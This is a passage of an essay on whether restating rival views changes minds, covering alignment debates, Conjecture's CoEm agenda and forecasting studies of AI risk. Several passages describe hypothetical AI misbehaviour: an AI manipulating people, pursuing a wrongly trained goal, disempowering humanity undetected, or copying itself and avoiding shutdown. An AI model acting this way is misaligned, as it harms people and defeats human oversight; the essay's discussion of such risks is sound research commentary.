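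The word "corrigibility" caused trouble because people used it in two ways. Yudkowsky, who had chosen the name, meant whatever stops an AI from wanting to kill its developers after they have built it slightly wrong. Shah used it for an AI that learns what people want, a meaning he associated with Christiano. Shah and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had once kept the two meanings apart, and he worried that he had forgotten to. The word's history was public, so this was mostly Shah's mistake.

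Yudkowsky also attributed the disagreement to optimists describing safe AI so abstractly that they could imagine it as powerful at one moment and harmless at the next. When Shah said that stories of disaster were just as vague, Yudkowsky offered as much detail as anyone wanted. He described a successor to MuZero, a program that learned to play games, which begins to manipulate people. Its developers recognise the warning but have no real remedy, and meanwhile AGI becomes easier for others to build. Shah could follow nearly all of this, but not what wrong goal the AI would have or how training would produce it. Yudkowsky said that this would be very hard to guess in advance, just as nobody could have predicted human desires from natural selection, and that he could only make up "weird false specifics".

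That is a reasonable answer, but it left Shah without an example of the step he doubted most. He complained that when he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, the explanations he got were often circular, because they described how an AI that already had one would kill people. Yudkowsky agreed that the question deserved an answer and later added the arguments about natural selection and mistaken ratings. Shah had already listed similar arguments without endorsing them.

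*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* includes an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks small groups with surprising beliefs develop a private language. Sceptics rarely bother to learn it, and then object to the conclusion in general terms while ignoring the specific arguments. This may describe many of Yudkowsky's critics, but Shah learned enough of the language to pass Soares's test.

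Shah also tended to treat "the Eliezer/Nate view" as a single position, and on 7 November he named the difficulty of alignment as the likely crux. Yudkowsky had opened his debate with Ngo by saying that alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult", but Soares was hesitant about this crux in the chat. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because of extraordinary technical difficulty alone. He was pessimistic largely because almost nobody was working on the problems he considered central. Yudkowsky might therefore have accepted a restatement that Soares would reject.

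Shah's research priorities do not seem to have changed. He replied to Soares's post that he was still trying to solve the problem in the situations he expected, and still found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky thought a sharp left turn so likely. Ngo wrote that his debate with Yudkowsky had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. He thought more debate would probably run into the same disagreements, so he suggested that people instead try to adopt Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to reach its conclusions themselves and find new ways to explain them.

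## An intern writes an ideological Turing test of Conjecture's agenda, 2023–2024

Alexandre Variengien wrote an account of the AI safety company Conjecture's strategy as an intern there in the summer of 2023. He wrote it explicitly to pass an ideological Turing test, and published an edited version on LessWrong in February 2024, after the company responded well to it. He reported that the exercise made him think technical work was much less important than he had believed, and his later jobs partly fit that change. But he had also spent about six months among the people whose views he was describing, so it is hard to tell how much the writing itself contributed.

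### A technical agenda that made little sense alone

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021. When Variengien arrived in February 2023, people told him the company was pursuing cognitive emulation, or CoEm. Conjecture's *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems* defines CoEm as a design that limits what AI systems can do and makes them reason in ways people can understand and control.

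Suppose an accountant wants help with a tax return. A single large model could read all the receipts and produce a total, but the accountant would have no reliable way to see how it got there. A system built on CoEm principles might use a small model to copy the amount from each receipt, ordinary code to add them, and another small model to pick the relevant tax rule. The accountant could then check each step. Variengien said a system becomes more "bounded" as more of its reasoning moves out of large models and into small, visible steps. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring similar ideas.

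Variengien was confused because much of what he saw at Conjecture had little to do with this research. CoEm also looked like a poor bet on its own. One LessWrong reader complained that it was disconnected from all other work on AI and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

To understand Conjecture, Variengien asked himself how he would argue for pursuing CoEm and everything around it if the decision were his. He concluded that CoEm was one part of a larger plan that also involved politics and public communication, and he called the plan "triggering a narrative bifurcation".

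This question differs slightly from an ideological Turing test, in which the writer has to give the reasons Conjecture's leaders would give. Variengien instead looked for reasons that would have persuaded him, which could easily have turned into steelmanning. He reduced the risk by getting comments from people at Conjecture. He also presented the first two parts of the document as his own general ideas about society, and warned that he did not necessarily agree with the later parts, which described Conjecture.

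### The case for breaking the default

Variengien began by arguing that people can consciously consider only a few ideas at a time, so their minds discard most ideas before they notice them. He compared this to a newspaper whose readers never find out which articles the editor rejected. In his account, belonging to a group gradually changes which ideas a person notices and what they regard as doing nothing. Someone who has spent years making AI more capable doesn't feel they are deciding to go to work each morning, but would need a reason to stay at home. He thought groups shape the future mainly in this way.

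In his account, Conjecture believed that AI companies had set a default of this kind for the whole world. The default included some safety measures, such as research at the companies and audits of large training runs. But it also rested on the assumption that nobody could stop progress, and that developers would keep building larger systems they didn't understand and try to make them safe afterwards, which Conjecture regarded as Russian roulette.

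Conjecture thought that many people who worried about AI had accepted the default without noticing. It mainly meant effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They hoped that enough safety research would eventually make the companies' path safe, and those who worked on policy often asked for modest rules. Conjecture wanted a single international project to develop advanced AI. Variengien cited three examples as evidence that governments can control technology strictly: the international ban on human cloning research, American control of nuclear research during the Second World War and the COVID-19 lockdowns. These show that strict controls are possible, but Conjecture's plan would need controls that were both lasting and international. The lockdowns were temporary, and the wartime controls covered only one country's research.

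If companies get their influence by making their plans seem normal, proposing improvements to those plans may make them seem more normal still. Conjecture therefore wanted to offer a complete alternative and promote it too loudly for people to ignore. This reasoning explains its unusual doubts about evaluations. Even if testing made AI models slightly safer, governments might decide that testing was enough. The same reasoning explains why Conjecture judged AI companies by their actions and binding commitments, however well-meaning their employees were, and expected to be their adversary.

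CoEm makes more sense as part of this plan. Most researchers who design safety methods try to limit the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, because companies are unlikely to pay a high one. CoEm's designers accepted a high tax because they assumed they would control how AI was built and that governments would stop anyone from building a cheaper, more dangerous system. If a CoEm system cost five times as much to run as an ordinary one, a company could afford to use it only if its competitors had to follow the same rules. Variengien knew of only two other agendas with similar assumptions: Davidad's Open Agency Architecture and a proposal for provably safe AI by Max Tegmark and others.

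The LessWrong reader who said CoEm would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful was therefore right, but Conjecture had already accepted this. A critic would do better to ask whether the political campaign could work, as another reader did by asking what would happen if some developers kept building systems nobody understood. Variengien replied that the plan assumed enough international enforcement to prevent this. That may describe Conjecture's view correctly, but it doesn't explain how to secure that enforcement, which is the hardest part of the plan.

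### Acceptance and objections

Variengien seems to have passed an acceptance test, but the evidence is weaker than for Hubinger's account of Olah or Zhu's account of Christiano. Members of Conjecture commented on a draft and the company liked the result, but the published version doesn't quote anyone at Conjecture on which parts are right, or show what Variengien changed. He also defined Conjecture's vision as the ideas behind its major decisions, which most employees might not share, so the best judges would have been the few people who made those decisions.

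One reader, who had thought Conjecture's plan was mainly technical, wrote that the document had changed their opinion of the company and made its agenda look much more coherent. The reader thought anyone who wanted to work on alignment should read the opening parts about society, but that the parts about Conjecture were more optional.

Another reader complained that Variengien had adopted Conjecture's framing of a battle between narratives without arguing that Conjecture's preferred narrative would make the world safer. This reader favoured cooperating with AI companies, partly because of the "unilateralist's curse". When several groups can each take a risky action alone, the group that most overestimates the action's benefits is the most likely to act. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one will act is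 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The reader wanted Conjecture's supporters to test the beliefs behind their pessimism and talk more to reasonable people who disagreed.

It's a little unfair to criticise an ideological Turing test for using its subject's framing, because a writer has to do that to pass. But the reader had noticed a real gap. Variengien explained why someone who already thought the default path was far too dangerous might try to break it. He wrote much less about why it was so dangerous, and linked to another post for the details.

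Variengien kept some distance from the view he was restating. He ended his description of Conjecture by warning that its adversarial attitude could make its staff worse at noticing their own mistakes, and that other people might eventually ignore the company. When a reader questioned Conjecture's doubts about evaluations, he offered what he called a steelman of its position, arguing that testing organisations depended on AI companies for access to models, that nobody could tell how much more a model might do with better tools, and that limits on computing power would be harder to cheat. Speaking for himself, he was optimistic that governments would soon give independent auditors a legal right of access, which he thought would stop evaluations from reinforcing the companies' default.

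### What Variengien worked on next

Variengien had been an interpretability researcher. Variengien lists six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research before he joined Conjecture, where his master's thesis was also about interpretability. (He was looking for large-scale patterns that recur in different language models, something like organs.)

In December 2023 Variengien began helping to set up an AI safety centre in Paris, which became the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). CeSIA says its purpose is to reduce risks from AI through education and information, but Variengien's main project there was still technical. He led the development of BELLS, a benchmark for testing the filters that companies put on the inputs and outputs of language models. According to OECD's *Alexandre Variengien*, the project connected technical research with governance by giving outsiders a way to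 evaluate safety measures.

From October 2024 to May 2025 he worked in the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office, preparing to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. He then spent five months on a research fellowship, where he wrote a science-fiction story and an essay about other ways of fitting AI into society. Since November 2025 he has been building AI tools to help online communities reason better.

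These jobs fit the change he reported. He moved from studying the insides of language models to regulation, and then to how groups form their beliefs, which was also the subject of the document's opening parts. No other writer with a restatement on record both credited the exercise with changing their views and changed direction so clearly soon afterwards. However, Variengien said only that the exercise changed his opinions, not that it led him to any particular job.

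He also did not fully adopt Conjecture's agenda. BELLS is a form of evaluation, a method Conjecture distrusted, and the AI Act is closer to the incremental regulation Conjecture thought inadequate than to a single international project.

### Immersion and other explanations

Variengien's own theory implies that he might have changed his mind without writing anything. He believed that spending a long time in a group changes which ideas occur to people and which seem normal, and he had been at Conjecture for about six months. There he could hear its arguments from people who believed them, as Mill recommended, and watch those people act on them. An outsider who wrote an equally accurate document from published sources would not have had this exposure.

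Working at Conjecture did not make its strategy obvious to him, though. He arrived confused by the emphasis on CoEm, and worked out how the parts of the strategy fitted together by asking what would make him choose them. He coined the phrase "narrative bifurcation" for the document, and later found the idea useful for thinking about AI safety in general. So writing the document probably gave him at least a clearer way to organise what he had absorbed. It is much less clear whether it also lowered his opinion of technical work, or whether he would have reached the same conclusion by talking to his colleagues.

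The only evidence that the writing had this effect is Variengien's own report, which he published about six months after finishing the first version. He did not publish a ranking of technical and political work from before he joined Conjecture, so nobody can check how much his opinion changed. People can also misjudge what changed their minds, particularly when they remember one distinct project better than months of conversation.

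Politics also changed quickly between the first version and publication, as Britain set up its AI Safety Institute and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Variengien added a note to the document saying that effective altruists had become much more involved in policy since he drafted it. Someone who had never heard of Conjecture could have decided in 2023 that policy work had become more promising. The EU also created its AI Office after Variengien wrote the first version, which opened up new jobs.

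Variengien's other colleagues may have influenced him too. Charbel-Raphaël, who co-founded CeSIA and commented on drafts of the document, argued in 2023 that most people drawn to AI safety by interpretability should work on something else. Variengien was an interpretability researcher at the time, so the argument applied to him.

### Alfour and Christiano, December 2022

Two months before Variengien arrived, Conjecture had tried to understand other researchers by talking to them. Miotti (2023) wrote in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* that the aims were to bring out people's positions, find their cruxes and publish the debates where possible. Alfour and Christiano held one of these discussions on Slack on 11 December 2022, and Conjecture later published the transcript.

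Christiano began by guessing that Alfour knew his views better than he knew Alfour's. Alfour explained that he was pessimistic because companies were racing to build AGI, little time was left, and alignment depended on abstract concepts that people are bad at breaking down, testing and agreeing on. He expected alignment to receive 1–5% of total investment in AI, while Christiano expected 5–50%. Christiano realised that these figures didn't reflect their real disagreement, because Alfour would not count much of that spending as useful alignment work.

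They then discussed Christiano's hope that AI assistants could help people judge another AI's plans. Alfour worried that the planning AI might learn to plan years ahead while its supervisor could still judge only short-term plans. Christiano asked how the planner could learn this without the supervisor learning it in the same way.

Alfour offered to answer and to predict what Christiano would say next, which was a small ideological Turing test. He described an AI that practises increasingly complicated real tasks until it can invent new methods. He then gave up on predicting Christiano's reply, saying, "I am not sure I can predict your answer, sorry".

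Christiano mostly repeated his earlier question. Alfour had not explained why the supervisor wouldn't improve too, or why the planner would want to kill everyone, and Christiano compared the missing step to "and then a miracle occurs". Part of the trouble was that Alfour did not know how closely Christiano meant to connect the two AIs, and so could hardly have predicted Christiano's answer. Christiano explained that they would be parts of the same model and see the same data, so if the planner used a calculator, the supervisor would see the result.

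They also found a crux. Alfour feared that even a well-aligned model would become part of a larger system, including its tools, its notes and other models, that nobody had aligned. Both agreed in principle that a model with even pencil and paper could think in ways it could not on its own. Conjecture added in its summary that such a system could deliberately disempower humanity without representing that fact internally, so looking inside the model would not reveal the danger. Christiano thought the explanation was incomplete. If the danger is that an aligned AI will build or join a system that is harder to align, someone still has to explain where the failure starts and why people checking the AI's plans would miss it.

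The discussion and Variengien's document explain mostly different parts of Conjecture's position, and a full restatement would need both. In the discussion, Alfour gave some of the reasons for thinking alignment was extremely difficult, but a reader would not guess from it that Conjecture wanted to change how the public thought about AI. Variengien explained that ambition but mostly took the difficulty of alignment for granted.

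The discussion exposed a specific misunderstanding in one sitting because Christiano was there to answer. But Alfour never tried to set out Christiano's whole case, and Conjecture's summary doesn't mention either man changing his priorities. Variengien had months to write a complete account, and he had less reason than Alfour to defend an existing position.

Conjecture found it hard to arrange more discussions. It reported in its retrospective that it had invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and MIRI, among others. Most were very interested, but many said their employers would not let them share their views publicly, even though participants could edit the transcript or veto its publication. One OpenAI researcher took part, but OpenAI strongly recommended against publishing the discussion, so it stayed private. Conjecture had only two discussions ready to publish,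 with Christiano and John Wentworth, and a third was awaiting approval at DeepMind. The DeepMind participant worried that the retrospective would give readers a mistaken impression of DeepMind. Conjecture paused the project, citing the time it took and the resistance it met.

Public restatements of a research agenda probably look more successful than restatements usually are, because employers can veto publication. Variengien published his document after Conjecture had praised it, and an intern whose account annoyed the company might have kept it private.

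### CoEm by 2026

Conjecture still presented CoEm as its main research agenda in March 2026, according to a copy of its research page in Longterm Wiki's *Research Publications*. The wiki describes the aim as building intermediate systems with predictable limits, a simpler near-term step than aligning AGI. This is more modest than Variengien's version, in which CoEm assumed "a total shift in the paradigm used to create advanced AI systems". He may have overstated the technical ambition, or Conjecture may have reduced it later.

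The research page is weak evidence that CoEm was still making progress, because a company can leave a page online long after the work has slowed. The political conditions Variengien described have not been met. Several companies still compete to build the most capable models, and no international body can require them to use a more expensive design. Leahy, who led Conjecture until 2026, is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. His move fits Variengien's conclusion that CoEm was only one part of what Conjecture's leaders were trying to do.

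## Experiments on whether arguing the other side changes minds

People who have to argue for a position usually move a little towards it, even if it was assigned at random. Summarising an opponent's arguments may do less. In 2023, people who were worried about AI risk and people who were not spent two months discussing and summarising each other's views, but their forecasts remained far apart. No published experiment seems to have tested whether restating a rival research agenda changes what a researcher works on.

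The restatements by alignment researchers can't show whether arguing the other side changes minds, because the writers chose to make them. Variengien, who reported a change of mind, had also spent months among Conjecture's staff. Brand, Brady and Stafford's study could not measure a change either. An experimenter can avoid these problems by randomly assigning the side each person argues.

### Debaters who did not choose their side

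Debating tournaments already assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Each debater learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour. They answered questions just before and just after the debate, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

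Some questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one question was whether more than 35% of British people surveyed in 2018 thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. Debaters estimated the chance that supporters of the motion would win at least half of the debates on it in other rooms. They also divided a small sum between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

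The table shows how much more the answers favoured the motion among debaters who had to support it than among those who had to oppose it.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (0–100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that supporters would win elsewhere (0–100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations (nine possible splits) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

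Only the donation gap before the debate was small enough to be due to chance. The apparent growth in the confidence gap is misleading, because only the two online tournaments asked that question after the debate, and their gap before it was 6.9 points. Schwardmann and colleagues found no clear evidence that debating widened or narrowed the gaps.

These figures combine the movement of both sides. A comparison with the tournament's adjudicators suggested that each side moved equally, in which case the typical debater's belief in a convenient fact shifted by between three and four points. The shift was small, but it followed 15 minutes' preparation for a side the debater had not chosen. In the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap in factual beliefs after a debate remained on the second day. A prize ten times as large made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was less than half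 as large among experienced debaters as among the others, but experienced debaters were no less biased about which side would win.

The shift did not make debaters better informed. A debater who put the probability of a statement at *p* won the prize with probability

*1 − (R − p)²*,

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. The adjudicators, who had no side to defend, had a 69.3% chance of winning on average, compared with about 65.5% for the debaters. (Both groups were overconfident, since anyone who always answered 50% would have had a 75% chance.) A researcher who warms to a rival agenda after writing its case may be experiencing the same bias. The new opinion could be right, but the warmth itself is poor evidence for it.

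The same bias should affect researchers who never attempt a restatement. They argue for their own agenda in every grant application and conference talk, often for years, without ever being assigned the other side. Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to people thinking of more arguments for their own side without allowing for the imbalance. Writing a rival's case could partly correct this, though it introduces a bias of its own.

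Hearing the other side did not remove the bias. In the online tournaments, the gaps between the sides persisted even though debaters could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. Political differences seemed to shrink, however. Debaters' factual beliefs favoured the side that matched their politics by 4.6 points before the debates and by 1.4 afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because many debaters had been arguing against their own politics. This result comes closest to what supporters of the ideological Turing test hope for, but the fall is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be chance.

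### How large the effect is elsewhere

Laboratory experiments have usually found larger effects. Schwardmann and colleagues compared the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Before the debates, the factual beliefs of debaters assigned to opposite sides differed by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.87 in seven earlier studies. If the answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.26 means that a random debater assigned to support the motion would give a more favourable answer than a random debater assigned to oppose it about 57% of the time. A gap of 0.87 raises this to about 73%, and it would be 50% if the assignment had no effect.

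The laboratory figure is probably too high. Researchers may have chosen topics on which people were especially easy to sway, and journals tend to publish striking results. Schwardmann and colleagues knew of only one of these experiments that anyone had repeated exactly, a study published in 1995 in which people bargained over a fictitious lawsuit. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated it in 2019 and found an effect about half as large.

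In the lawsuit experiment, people who knew which side they represented before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than people who found out afterwards. Someone new to alignment might therefore benefit from reading the cases for several agendas before joining a team that works on one of them. An established researcher can't do this and needs another way to judge the evidence fairly.

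Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduces bias. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in all, one on how people judge evidence about a social issue and the other on how people check their impressions of someone's personality. When judging a study, for example, some participants had to ask themselves whether they would have rated it the same way if its results had favoured the other side. These prompts reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair as possible.

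A researcher can use this method without restating anyone's whole case. For example, a supporter of interpretability might blame the tools' poor results in *AuditBench* on a weak AI investigator. They should then ask whether they would have complained about the investigator if the tools had worked.

### Writing as yourself or as your opponent

In an ideological Turing test, the writer has to argue for the other side using the reasons its supporters actually have. This may make the exercise less persuasive to the writer than simply arguing for the other side. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) reports three experiments in which a total of 2,734 people wrote arguments for a view they opposed. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers expected that imagining being someone with that view immediately beforehand might help,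 since taking another person's perspective often reduces stereotypes and brings people closer together.

Taking an opponent's perspective made people less receptive to the opponent's view, and writing arguments for that view changed their attitudes less than it did for people who wrote as themselves. Catapano and colleagues attribute this to the arguments people chose. People who imagined being an opponent wrote arguments that appealed to the opponent's values, which they didn't share, while people who wrote as themselves could pick arguments that appealed to their own. The effect was smaller when the imagined opponent had values similar to the writer's.

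This is awkward for Bensinger, who preferred restating a view to steelmanning it. People who steelman a view can leave out reasons they find unconvincing, so steelmanning may make them more open to it than restating it accurately would. But Catapano and colleagues measured openness, not accuracy. A researcher could become more favourable to agent foundations by inventing an attractive case for it, without learning what its proponents plan to do. Rhia Catapano, the lead researcher, concluded in the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* that self-persuasion can shift entrenched views but perspective-taking can undermine it.

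The backfire effect may be weaker between alignment researchers, because they mostly want the same thing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes that people disagree about AI risk mainly over forecasts, causes and what intelligence is, and much less over morality. However, researchers also differ over what makes work worthwhile. An experimentalist writing as an agent-foundations researcher might emphasize the beauty of a proof, realize that this doesn't appeal to them, and end up less interested in agent foundations than before. They might do better to write the restatement first and then ask separately which of its reasons they personally accept.

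### Two months of discussing AI risk

The best evidence on AI comes from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that their opinions hardly converged after months of debate and millions of words.

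Some readers thought the participants had not understood each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. One participant admitted he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some clever people thought recent progress was hype. He said he had not been ready to explain why he disagreed.

The institute therefore organised a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were worried about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Every two weeks each participant had a video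 call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and could question AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the other group's arguments for that side.

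| Argument, as its supporters gave it | Did the other group's summary include it? |
|---|---|
| **Low risk:** Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
| There is too little evidence that AI will want to harm people | No |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | Partly: people could notice and stop dangerous AI |
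| 2100 is too soon | Not as a separate point |
| **High risk:** Survival requires many things to go right | No |
| Past rates are a poor guide to something so new | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Yes |
| AI systems with very different goals will probably seek power and resources | Yes, but with less confidence |
| Alignment is a hard, unsolved problem | Yes |
| Developers have incentives to be careless | Yes |

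Rosenberg and colleagues concluded in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. That seems right for most of the arguments, but both summaries had important omissions. The sceptics left out the first argument on the worried group's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Someone who believes this treats disaster as the default and expects sceptics to explain how people will avoid it. The worried group did not separately list the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon, although two of its members mentioned how extraordinary the necessary economic growth would be. Yet timing was one of the largest disagreements. The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450.

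The exercise was also not quite an ideological Turing test, because the researchers, not the participants, decided that the summaries matched. They never asked participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it had not. Each person needed to name only three arguments after hearing them for two months, so a good summary might show memory more than understanding. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

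### How far the forecasts moved

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. The median worried participant gave 25%. After two months, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the worried group's estimate had gone from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times.

Even this small convergence was only partly due to the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously. Only one clearly cited an argument about the risk itself, which was about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected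 a typo. The project had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without talking to opponents, so nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

The sceptics' forecasts barely moved, but this doesn't show that they were closed-minded. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% has a probability *q* of later rising to at least 1%. Then *q* × 1% cannot be more than 0.1%, so *q* is at most 10%. A consistent sceptic should therefore expect at least a 90% chance of staying below 1%, whatever arguments they are about to hear.

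The participants found only weak cruxes. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they believed theories about it, while the worried group's most important questions were about progress in alignment, so evidence that would reassure one group would often not change the other's view.

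The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. So the discussions clarified the disagreement but did little to reduce it.

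Rosenberg and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute also checked the accuracy of the earlier tournament's short-term forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known by then. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Neither group's record therefore gives the other a reason to defer to it. Both groups predicted that some advances would come later than they did. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

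Opponents may change their minds more often when they collect new evidence together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 academics from 13 adversarial collaborations, most of which ran joint studies to test competing predictions. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One team found that its own choice of analysis had caused part of the conflict. Another participant doubted that people change their minds much and said they only become a little more open.

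These figures are probably too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. They also rely on people's memories, sometimes of projects that finished decades earlier. But the contrast with the AI forecasters is plausible, because collaborators can run a study that may contradict a prediction both sides have agreed on, whereas forecasters cannot yet check a forecast about 2100.

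### Can anyone pass a complete test and still disagree?

A supporter of the ideological Turing test could reply that none of these people took a demanding enough version of it. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* describes a version in which the imitator has to fool expert judges throughout a very long debate, without leaving out relevant information or making the other side look irrational. The judges can use any argument that the imitator would normally use against the view.

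The argument is that nobody can pass this test while holding a decisive objection to the view they are imitating. The judges could raise that objection, and the imitator would have no honest answer that made the view look reasonable. Saying that the two sides start from different assumptions wouldn't help an imitator who had a decisive reason to prefer their own, because the judges could raise that reason too. So anyone who passes must accept that the other side is rational from some point of view, and that they cannot refute that point of view.

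As a reader pointed out in reply to the post, some people hold a view only because they haven't heard the best objection to it, and others have heard it and have no good answer. Someone who understood these people perfectly would still fail the complete test, because the view can't be defended against the questions. Caplan's original test was supposed to measure whether the imitator understood the view, but the complete test also measures whether the view is any good, so a failure doesn't show whether the imitator's understanding or the view was at fault.

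The argument also doesn't prove that someone who passes must come to agree, and the post doesn't claim that it does. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that current AI systems will give no useful warning of how later ones fail, and another puts the chance at 80%. They then learn of a result that is twice as likely if there will be no useful warning. The first researcher's odds go from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%, and the second's from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree. The first could still pass by starting from 80% and answering every question as the second would.

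That researcher might still feel some pressure to move, because it seems arbitrary to trust their own figure if they have no better reason for starting at 20% than their colleague has for starting at 80%. Some philosophers think that people in this position should meet roughly in the middle, here about 61%, while others think they may keep their own starting points. The complete test cannot settle that dispute, so the strong claim that passing forces agreement needs an extra premise that many people reject.

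Nobody in the alignment cases has taken anything like the complete test. Shah's short answer satisfied Soares, but long questioning would probably have exposed his confusion about why Soares was so confident, and Shah would have failed. His disagreement is therefore not a counterexample to the argument. Better candidates are people who used to hold a view, such as Christiano, who started with MIRI's approach. They may remember how a believer would answer almost anything. Whether they could pass would depend on why they left, because anyone who left over one decisive objection would have no honest answer when the judges raised it.

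Even if everyone who passed agreed, this would not show that the test had persuaded them. The rules exclude anyone with a decisive objection, so the people who pass were probably sympathetic from the start.

### The cost of being seen to listen

People may also avoid learning an opponent's case because their own side disapproves. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes 11 experiments on this by Hussein and Wheeler (2024). In the first, American adults read about John, a member of their own political party. Twitter had recommended that he follow the account of a supporter of the other party. Some participants read that John followed the account to hear the supporter's perspective, and others that he blocked it. Those who read that he blocked it liked him much better.

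The effect persisted but was smaller when the account belonged to a typical supporter of the other party instead of a caricature. Hussein and Wheeler also found it with political rallies and lectures, and on issues including climate change, immigration and military spending. It was stronger among people who thought the other party's members were immoral. When the account's owner was not typical of their party, participants preferred John to follow it.

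Stafford considers the finding credible but questions how far it extends. All the experiments used simple ratings by people recruited online, who may have guessed what the researchers expected and had nothing to lose by disapproving of a fictional man. In ordinary life, people usually know more about each other than which party they support.

Alignment researchers seldom think a colleague is immoral for preferring another agenda, so the penalty within the field is probably small. It could be larger between people who work at AI companies and people who think those companies are endangering everyone. An employee who published a sympathetic account of the case for shutting down their employer would take a greater risk than John did. On LessWrong the incentive may be reversed, because many readers admire people who change their minds in public. Writers' reports of whether they were persuaded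 could therefore be wrong in either direction.

The opinions of friends and colleagues can also matter for better reasons. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups said that a change of mind among their own peers would tell them a lot about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this more likely reflected trust than conformity, since participants would assume that people whose judgement they respected had learned something important. If so, persuading one respected interpretability researcher might do more to change a team's views than giving everyone on it a restatement to read.

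### When a new belief should leave the work unchanged

A person can learn a great deal from a rival's case and still be right to act as before. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance, so moving from one forecast to the other would not have changed the policy this person favoured. Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters likewise changed their beliefs more than their donations.

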